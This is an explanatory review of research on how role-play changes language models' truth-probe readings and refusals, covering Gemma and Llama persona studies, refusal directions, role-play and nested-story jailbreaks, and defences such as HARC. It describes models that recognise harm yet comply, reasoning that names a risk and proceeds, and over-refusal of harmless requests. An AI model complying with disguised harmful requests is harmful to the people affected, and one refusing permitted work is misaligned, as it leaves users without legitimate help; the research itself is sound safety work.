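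They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. This happened in nearly all the layers where the probe could detect factuality. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as this table of its accuracy shows.

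| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because to mark the answers about consciousness, the researchers had to decide what is true about a model's experiences, which people dispute. Gemma had written neither conversation, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because its representations changed in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues had a live conversation with it about consciousness, using almost the same user messages.

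### Playing a part and telling a story

A reversed margin could mean that the conversation had lastingly persuaded the model or that the model was playing a part. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the representations swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lasting persuasion would not reverse with every change of speaker, so the researchers favour the role-play explanation.

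The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras moved much of the way back, but not enough for the probe to do better than chance. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the probe's readings can differ from the model's answers.

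Stories changed the representations much less than the conversation about consciousness had. In two further conversations, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt less when the pretence is explicit. The timing of the questions may also matter. The user asked them after the story had ended, as one might question a reader who has finished a novel, whereas in the conversations the model was still in its role. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the question inside the story, for example by having one character ask another whether anyone lives in the sun. If the representations flipped there, the explicit fictional label would not explain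 why they had stayed stable before.

The familiarity of the fiction may matter too. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models' judgements shift when claims that are neither true nor false of the real world are treated as true. Newly invented claims generally shifted the judgements more than claims from well-known fiction, which probably appeared in the models' training data.

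The reversal was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change, possibly because it makes less use of a long conversation. These results give no reason to expect the effect to disappear as models grow.

Context can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push moved its answers to questions about chakras towards "no". After the consciousness conversation, the direction's effect was largely unchanged. Developers therefore can't assume that a steering vector tested in short prompts will have the same effect in a long role-play. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality representation influences Gemma's answers, because they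 found the direction at the token before the answer, while the factuality probe used the answer itself.

### Darwin and the ether

Sturgeon and colleagues gave models 15 personas whose beliefs are well documented. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If the role has no effect on a model's representation of truth, the probe should give similar results for both sets.

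They induced each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer process, trained the model on responses based on a written account of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in character.

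When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, stayed in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with 32 biographical facts.

The results use two scales that are easy to confuse. One is uncalibrated and compares how far the two kinds of false claim moved in the probe's raw units:

protection gap = change in score of believed falsehoods − change in score of rejected falsehoods

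The gap was +0.86 with the system prompt, +0.46 with biographical facts, +0.93 after fine-tuning and +0.56 after Open Character Training. The gap after fine-tuning arose because the scores of the rejected falsehoods fell, while those of the believed falsehoods barely moved.

On the calibrated scale, 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average score of ordinary true ones. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods believed in the persona's time by only 0.05, to 0.43, while claims that were accepted then and are still true today scored 0.86. The falsehoods must have started at about 0.38, so these plausible old errors already scored well above ordinary false statements before the model took on any role.

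Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to the claims. They had the model assert a claim in character and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned personas defended 14.2% of believed falsehoods and 0.5% of rejected ones, compared with 64.9% of the claims that were accepted in their time and are still true. The model often retracted a claim but stayed in character. This might partly be good acting, since the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty alone would not produce such a large difference between true and false claims.

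### The comparison with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions on other subjects. They compared this model with the ones they had trained to play characters. The last column shows how often the model answered a further question as though the false claim were true.

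| Training | Calibrated lift | Falsehoods defended | Consistent further answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

One hypothesis they offer is that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview.

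The probe and the behaviour agree less closely than the table suggests. The +0.28 is the average for the two kinds of false claim that moved the most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, while the 56% covers all 13 categories. Averaging the published lifts over all 13 gives about +0.11, roughly the same as for Open Character Training. Claims about ordinary facts moved by only about 0.01, yet the misaligned models defended those at high rates too, so some of the 56% must come from a general reluctance to back down.

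The figure for Open Character Training isn't quite comparable either. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues report a calibrated gap of +0.124 between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, but they measured the lift for emergent misalignment at layer 56.

Other evidence still suggests that emergent misalignment changes the model more than playing a part does. One Llama model was trained on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice and another on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace. The medical-advice model showed a lift of +0.44 and defended 45.8% of the falsehoods, while the Lovelace model showed a lift of +0.17 and defended 3.3%, although the claims still differed between the two models.

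Retraining the probe for each fine-tuned model did not create the lift. The original probe showed an even larger lift for atrocity denial, +0.48 compared with +0.29 for the retrained probe. This check was needed because the truth direction had rotated in the misaligned model. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation, compared with about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning.

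Open Character Training shows that training a model to play a character can go beyond surface imitation. After this training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Unlike a prompt, this training changes the model's weights. Any effect a prompt has on a model's representations is gone when the next conversation starts without it, whereas people can still believe a false fact from a story after they finish reading.

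### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies put a model into a role and applied a truth probe, but they differ in almost every other respect. One found a reversal and the other found a small shift.

| | Gemma conversations | Llama personas |
|---|---|---|
| How the role arises | Over several exchanges | From a prompt, biographical facts or training |
| Claims tested | The topic of the conversation | Beliefs of a period, whether or not anyone has mentioned them |
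| Token measured | The answer "Yes" or "No" | The last token of a statement |
| Whose turn | The model's | The user's |
| Comparison | Right and wrong answers to one question | Two sets of false claims, or one set before and after |

A model playing a role may represent its own words as true or false by the standards of the role, and a user's words by the standards of reality. Gemma would then treat "Yes" as the right thing for its character to say, while Llama could represent a sentence about the ether as false because it came from the user. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

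Some evidence suggests that a probe's results depend on the exact token it is applied to. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe applied to the last token of the statement scored 0.63 on personas that contradict the facts, where 0.5 is chance. A version applied to the end-of-turn marker scored 0.90. Researchers who measured only the statement could have concluded that the information was mostly missing.

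But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's own turn, so whose turn they appear in can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of topics seems to me a more promising explanation. During the chakras conversation, Gemma's representations of generic facts held steady, and only those of the claims under discussion reversed. Llama's biographical prompts and training answers dealt mostly with a character's life and opinions, so many of the tested claims had probably never come up, which might be why their representations held steady too.

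Researchers could test both explanations with a single model. After the model had discussed the ether as Darwin for several turns, they would compare how it represented claims about the ether with how it represented other Victorian errors that nobody had mentioned. They would place each claim in both the user's turn and the model's, and measure its representation at both tokens. If only the representations of the ether claims reversed, the topic would matter more than the turn.

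### What does a truth probe measure?

A probe can learn anything that correlates with truth, so a high score could also mean that the statement is likely to appear in text, or that the current speaker would assert it.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) examined how earlier sentences affect a probe. One of their questions is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The answer may follow a premise that the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct, or a counterfactual premise that it is incorrect. The table gives the average probabilities from one of their Llama 2 7B probes, which they trained on questions without premises.

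| What the text says about the true premises | Probability that the right answer is correct | Probability that the wrong answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| They are correct | 78% | 24% |
| They are incorrect | 59% | 41% |

Calling the premises incorrect narrowed the gap between the two answers from 54 points to 18. It should have made no difference if the model relied only on its own knowledge of New York. In another model, instruction tuning made the later layers depend more on what the text asserted. The direction also seems to play some part in the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise's representation along it towards "false", the probability of a conclusion that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten points.

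But unrelated sentences or strings of random characters often changed the output of probes trained without premises about as much as relevant premises did. Some of the shift during a long conversation could therefore be unrelated to the conversation's meaning. The Gemma experiments help rule this out, because results for the generic questions stayed stable after the same conversations.

The problem may also be smaller in newer models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but did better than chance on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on question answering, which suggests that they detect more than the form of a sentence.

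Even an instruction that adds no information can change the truth direction a probe learns. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with plain statements and again with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, which means they had very little in common. In some early layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labelled almost all negated sentences incorrectly. The models tested had only two to nine billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

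A probe trained on plain sentences might misread role-play because the prompt looks different. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this by presenting ordinary facts to Llama in chat format. At layer 56 their probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. This makes their results from layer 30 less reliable. In one of these results, fine-tuned personas were more likely to defend claims that had higher probe scores. That correlation was already weak (r = 0.21).

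Fiction shows most clearly that probes detect something broader than truth about the real world. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth, including statements about fictional worlds such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on ordinary facts worked well on the fictional statements, and vice versa. Since the events in these stories never happened, the probes must either treat "true in the story" much like "true" or respond to how often people write such sentences.

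The same probes failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. For this test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies, because they broke the instruction. A probe for literal truth should then rank nearly every pair of statements incorrectly, and a probe for what the speaker is supposed to say should rank nearly every pair correctly. The probes ranked about 55% of pairs correctly, so they didn't consistently measure either one. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a more general direction exists even if training on ordinary facts doesn't find it.

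A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting what the model represents as true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements deceptively, and its accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict whether it would answer "True" or "False", which Long and colleagues take as a sign that the factual information was intact. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and lying in this task means giving the opposite of the true answer. A probe could therefore have predicted the answer either by detecting the fact and reversing it or by detecting the answer the model was about to give.

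*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tried to separate these possibilities with more test sets. The standard truth probe scored 0.98 on data designed to rule out likelihood as an explanation, but only 0.07 on data designed to rule out compliance with an instruction. The second score is far below chance, which suggests that the probe was mostly responding to whether the model had done as it was told. Results were best when the probe's training data also included questions that force the model to give the opposite answer. The opposite-day training for Gemma was a similar remedy, but that probe still reversed during the chakras conversation, so a probe that withstands one kind of pretence may fail on another.

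Sturgeon and colleagues argue that their probe was not just detecting what the persona would say. They trained another probe to tell the falsehoods a persona believed from those it rejected, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity only moderately predicts whether one probe will work on another's data. It explained 56% of the variation, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. The calibrated scores are better evidence, because if the first probe had detected only what Darwin would say, the falsehoods he believed should have scored about as high as the truths he accepted, but they scored half as high.

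A role may also change more than what a model represents as true. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that a single harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint shifted the relations among many of a model's representations toward the matching ideology.

On this evidence, truth probes probably detect something like "correct to assert here". Their readings match the facts when a model speaks for itself, but can follow the role when the model has been speaking about the topic as someone else. Likelihood explains less of the evidence, although it may be why old scientific errors score higher than ordinary falsehoods. The two swings in the argument about consciousness also suggest that the model's usual view remains available while it plays the opposite role.

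This limits how useful a probe is for monitoring a chatbot for falsehoods. The probe could miss false medical advice from a character who has been giving it for several turns, and it could flag an actor's lines that mislead nobody. Testing the probe only on isolated facts would reveal neither problem. Even an accurate probe would show only that the model represents the advice as false, and none of these experiments tested whether that would lead the model to refuse.

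## What happens to refusal when a request is placed in a role or a story?

In language models, representing an answer as harmful is partly separate from refusing to give it. In experiments so far, giving the model a role can remove most refusals while its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what controls refusal in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer:

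refusal direction = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

Adding this vector to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B refused a question about the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Tests that removed the vector confirmed that refusal depended on it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which models decline for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction therefore doesn't make a model better at telling which requests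 to refuse. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more detail.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The models in the 2024 study refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. To distinguish the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

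The model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, tended to group by whether the model was going to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, but adding the refusal direction does that too. To separate the two, they followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Judging the request harmful would lead to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse would favour "No". Models switched from "No" to "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but generally kept answering "No" when the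 refusal direction was added.

The first of these results is the stronger one. A push towards refusal could hardly produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must be doing something else. In the second result, the model may still have represented the request as harmless, or the refusal direction may have made "No" more likely regardless of how the model represented the request. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting the words models use to refuse.

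Other studies find that recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe halfway through a model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it had a 94.6% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. But 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a harmful answer even though the model's activations already indicated danger. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two positions to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

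The gap may come partly from the order in which models learn. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the open model OLMo-3 7B using copies its developers released from many stages of training. Its representations of moral content formed during pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees but otherwise did not change them. The refusal direction had only a weak forerunner in the pretrained model (cosine similarity 0.155), so later training must have built most of it.

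In a test on 42 pairs of requests, OLMo's refusals depended on roughly a single direction for harm, while its moral judgements used much more of the moral content. Refusal may not have such a narrow basis in other models. In the same kind of test, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 7B was unclear.

### Following a request into a role

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested how role-play affects refusal, using 920 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They gave both versions to four open models, first plainly and then inside four role-play settings. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. In role-play,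 they refused 0% to 10% of the harmful requests, averaged over the four settings.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They call the result the harmful–benign contrast. They then compared the contrast in role-play, δ, with the contrast for the plain requests, r:

score = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

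A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. In an invented example with only two dimensions, suppose r is (4, 0). If δ is (3, 1), the score is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. If δ is (0.4, 1), it is 1.6 ÷ 16 = 0.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues computed this score at the tokens of the request, where they call it harmfulness retention, and at the formatting tokens that introduce the model's answer, where they call it refusal transfer. They considered only requests that the model had refused without role-play, and split them by whether the model still refused them in role-play. The table gives the scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

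| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | Where the answer begins, refusal lost | Where the answer begins, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 never refused in role-play, so it has no scores for refusals there. In the other three models, the score at the request was similar whether or not the model then refused. At the start of the answer, however, the score was two to three times as high when the model refused as when it did not. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores.

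The score is the length of the new contrast relative to the old one, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. For requests that Llama stopped refusing, the new contrast at the request was 99% as long as the old one, with a cosine of 0.81. Where the answer begins, the contrast had both shrunk and turned, to 29% of its old length with a cosine of 0.47.

### Does the signal get lost on the way?

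Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", which suggests that information about harm weakens between the request and the answer. The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

Part of the difference arises because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Instructions that come after the request therefore can't change the activations at the request or remove the contrast there. Activations where the answer begins can reflect the whole prompt. The researchers acknowledge this and say that they have not isolated a failure to pass information on.

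The low scores might also be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. With plain prompts, the models were about to refuse the harmful requests and, in most cases, to answer the harmless ones. The original contrast, measured where the answer begins, must therefore include the difference between refusing and answering. Once a role leads the model to answer both kinds of request, that difference disappears, even if the model still represents the harm in some other way. A shorter average contrast doesn't measure how much information about harm a probe could still recover. Truth probes have a similar problem, because they can track what a model is about to say as well as what it represents as true.

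A model can also keep refusing when most of the original contrast is gone. The scores were only 0.26 to 0.30 in the cases where the model still refused.

For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message and the role-play prompts didn't, so some of the change in those models could come from removing the message. Gemma shows the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the missing message can't be the whole explanation, but it is unclear from the study how much it contributed in the other three models.

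Some groups in the comparison between lost and kept refusals are also very small, because several settings had only a handful of kept refusals. The researchers repeated the comparison using only settings with at least 20 kept refusals, and with one shared reference contrast for both groups. The difference remained in all three models.

A model can comply with a request without giving a harmful answer, so the researchers also counted harmful answers separately. Two partial versions of the role-play prompts left refusal at about 24%, but 51% of the answers were harmful with one and 66% with the other. They also found that a part of a prompt that did little alone could have a large effect when combined with others, so safety tests that vary one part at a time could miss much of the problem.

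All four settings were professional or scholarly, so the results don't show what happens to refusal in a fairy tale or fantasy, such as the story of the peanut in love. A request from a supposed professional may seem more legitimate, and that is a different reason to comply than the request being part of fiction. The models had between 7 and 14 billion weights and date from 2024 and 2025, so current frontier models may behave differently.

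### Editing the activations to restore refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the activations where the answer begins, to test whether they influence refusal. In what they call repair, they added back what the role had taken away from the contrast:

new activation = old activation + α (r − δ)

where α sets the strength. In Llama, the best versions of this edit restored refusal for 100% of the requests that had lost it, in every setting. In Gemma and Qwen 2.5, the best versions restored between 71% and 100%. The prompts had not changed, so activations at this position clearly influence whether the model refuses.

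These percentages are weak evidence of how well the repair would work as a safeguard, because the researchers used the same requests to compute the edit, choose its layer and strength, and measure its success. They also applied it only to harmful requests. The repair was less dependable in Qwen3, where the best edit raised refusal by 100 percentage points in one setting and by 0.2 in another.

A second edit, which they call steering, was tested more fairly. They used one group of harmful requests to measure how the scenario part of the prompt changed the average activation, then reversed that change for 258 other harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Refusal of the harmful requests rose by 14 to 75 points across all four models. But refusal of harmless requests also rose a great deal in the two models for which they highlight this side effect.

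| Model | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59.2 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | +74.6 points | +87.4 points |

In Gemma, the edit raised refusal of harmless requests more than refusal of harmful ones, partly because Gemma already refused some of the harmful ones. The edit seems to have made Gemma more likely to refuse in general, much as adding the refusal direction does.

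The Llama figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between two neighbouring layers. At the first layer, the edit raised refusal of harmful requests by about 31 points and of harmless ones by less than 1. At the next, it raised them by about 87 and 66 points. So an edit can be selective, at least in one model and two settings, but the model still failed to refuse most harmful requests under the selective edit.

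The researchers traced part of the scenario's effect in Llama to three attention heads in a single layer. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same request without the scenario, the rate of harmful answers on new requests fell by 56 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads from the same layer did not have this effect. They then tested whether the three heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. The results changed when they merely reworded the instruction to analyse, so it remains unclear what the heads respond to.

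### Is the character the problem?

A role-play prompt gives the model a character as well as a setting, and the character might suppress refusal separately from the setting. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested this with steering instead of prompts. They strengthened a direction for a compliant character in Llama 3.1 8B, and its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, 56% of the responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

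Zhong and Li then removed the character's component from the activations, which restored refusal to 96.8%. Removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that the character acts late, when the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

Their design weakens this conclusion. They added the character at layer 20 of Llama's 32 layers, so it could not affect the earlier ones. The 96.8% comes from removing the component at that same layer, which undoes the addition. Removing it later is a better test because the layers in between can act on it first. Refusal returned to 85.9% when they removed it two layers later and to 49.8% when they removed it four layers later. A character described in a prompt is present from the first layer, so these experiments can't show where it has its effect.

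*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested role-play prompts on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is not a transformer. Role-play still defeated the model's refusals in 38.0% of cases when the researchers only strengthened its refusal direction, and in 79.5% when they only weakened a direction for the character. Doing both lowered the figure to 17.5%. This combination may not suit transformers, because their character and refusal directions were related in the opposite way.

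### Reasoning that names the risk and goes ahead

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them detect that a role is leading to a harmful response, but detecting this may not be enough to prevent it. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Haiming Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that models in a role sometimes identify a safety risk in their reasoning and then comply anyway. Qin and colleagues describe this as moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people avoid applying their own moral standards to their actions.

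The diagnosis of disengagement describes the pattern well, but a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it complied. A risk might appear in the reasoning because such remarks are common in the training data, without affecting the answer. Human disengagement also involves avoiding guilt, but a model could show this pattern without feeling any. Some readers reject a narrator's praise of cruelty because of their moral views, whereas in the cases Qin and colleagues describe, the moral concern appears in the model's reasoning but doesn't change its answer.

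Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on, which prevented few of the harmful answers in role-play. The share of harmful answers fell from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench.

Reasoning can also lead a model not to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS-20B represents harm when it decides whether to refuse, but that its reasoning can lead it either to refuse or to comply. A sentence that acknowledges danger is a useful warning sign for anyone monitoring such a model, but it doesn't mean the model will refuse.

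### Roles that make models more cautious

Roles don't always weaken refusal. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned character at first complied with more harmful requests than usual, but also refused more harmless ones. Over a long conversation, their refusal of harmful requests rose back towards the level of the same models without a character. In conversations focused on the character, their refusal of harmless requests also kept rising. The character had made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can't be seen from the refusal rate for harmful requests alone.

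A protective role can make a model's answers safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that gives a model a social role, such as a mother or a judge. On a benchmark of adversarial prompts, the method reduced DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs from 81.4% to 3.6%. Critics in similar roles also review and revise the answers, so the role given to the answering model may account for only part of the reduction.

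Models can also stay too close to their usual values when a story calls for different ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models portray 800 characters, from moral paragons to villains, and found that they systematically struggled with the antagonists. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which a character's values conflicted with ordinary morality, and the models tended to choose the moral option even when they were supposed to be in character.

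A model can fail in these ways and still stop refusing harmful requests in role-play, because the tests measure different things. A convincing villain has to sound cruel, but a novelist seldom needs the villain's plan to work outside the book. The benchmark requests are for help that could do real harm, and the role changes only the context around them. A model could therefore fail both tests by making a fictional poisoner too mild while giving accurate instructions for the poison.

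## What could keep safety knowledge in force inside imagined settings?

When a novelist asks for a scene in which a cook poisons a guest, a good remedy would let the model write the scene well without giving a usable poison recipe, even if a character in the story asks for one.

### Three measures and one example

Suppose a developer tests several remedies on 200 story requests. Half ask for harmless scenes with a poisoner in them. The other half use a story to ask for a recipe that someone could follow. Three measures are needed:

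harmful compliance = answers with a usable recipe ÷ requests for a recipe  
false refusal = refusals ÷ requests for a harmless scene  
quality = share of blind comparisons in which readers prefer the new model's scene to the original model's

A quality of 50% means that the remedy has done no damage. Here are some invented results:

| Model | Harmful compliance | False refusal | Quality of the scenes it writes |
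|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | – |
| Refuses nearly every story with poison in it | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Writes only mild, vague scenes | 3% | 2% | 15% |
| Writes the scene and leaves out the recipe | 3% | 4% | 48% |

The second model looks best if we measure only harmful compliance, but measuring false refusals shows that it refuses too many harmless requests. The false refusal rate doesn't reveal the third model's problem, which is that its writing is seldom good enough to keep, even though it rarely refuses a novelist's request.

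A study of harmful compliance has to count the responses that give a recipe, rather than the responses that lack a refusal. If a character in a novel asks the cook how she did it, the model can have her change the subject and continue the scene without giving the recipe. Both the novelist and the developer want this, but a study that only counted refusals would record it as a failure.

Refusals also complicate the comparison of quality, because a refused scene has no quality score. If refusals count as lost comparisons, the second model's score falls from 50% to 5%.

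Even a low rate of harmful compliance can be too high, because users can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of producing a recipe, 20 attempts have a 46% chance of producing at least one. That risk might be tolerable if the recipe is easy to find elsewhere, but not if it is for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

### Tying harm to refusal

In role-play, a model can recognise harm without refusing, so one remedy is to train it so that the two signals occur together. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a method that Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed to do this.

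They first tested three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal, much as role-play did in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal in place, and disguising it as a programming task suppressed both. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. For the persona and the rewording, both signals were now strong, but the model had already begun to comply. For the programming task, both were weaker.

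HARC therefore trains the model at both stages, on the prompt and on the answer. Let p(harm) be the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harmfulness direction, and p(refusal) the same for the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces

loss = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

where m is a target that both signals should reach. With invented figures, suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt gives p(harm) = 0.6 and p(refusal) = 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal alone. For harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both signals down to zero or below. Two more terms keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones and train it to write explicit refusals to harmful ones.

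This formula raises both signals on the harmful examples used in training, but it doesn't make one cause the other. Researchers have to test whether the two also rise together in a new kind of story.

DeepInception, one of the attacks tested, hides a request inside stories within stories. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same texts and with RepBend, another method that changes a model's representations. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

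| Model | Training | Nested stories succeed | Average of four attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 24.5% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| | refusal training | 9.0% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| | RepBend | 0.0% | 7.8% | 87.8% |
| | HARC | 1.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none added | 63.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| | refusal training | 9.0% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| | RepBend | 0.3% | 1.9% | 100% |
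| | HARC | 1.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend is a real example of the second model in the invented table. HARC did nearly as well as RepBend against nested stories and refused fewer harmless prompts than the original models. In Llama 3.1 70B, nested stories also succeeded less than 1% of the time after HARC training.

The comparison with ordinary refusal training doesn't show how much of this comes from the coupling, because that training also lacked the term that keeps answers to harmless prompts from changing. The missing term could account for some of the difference in false refusals.

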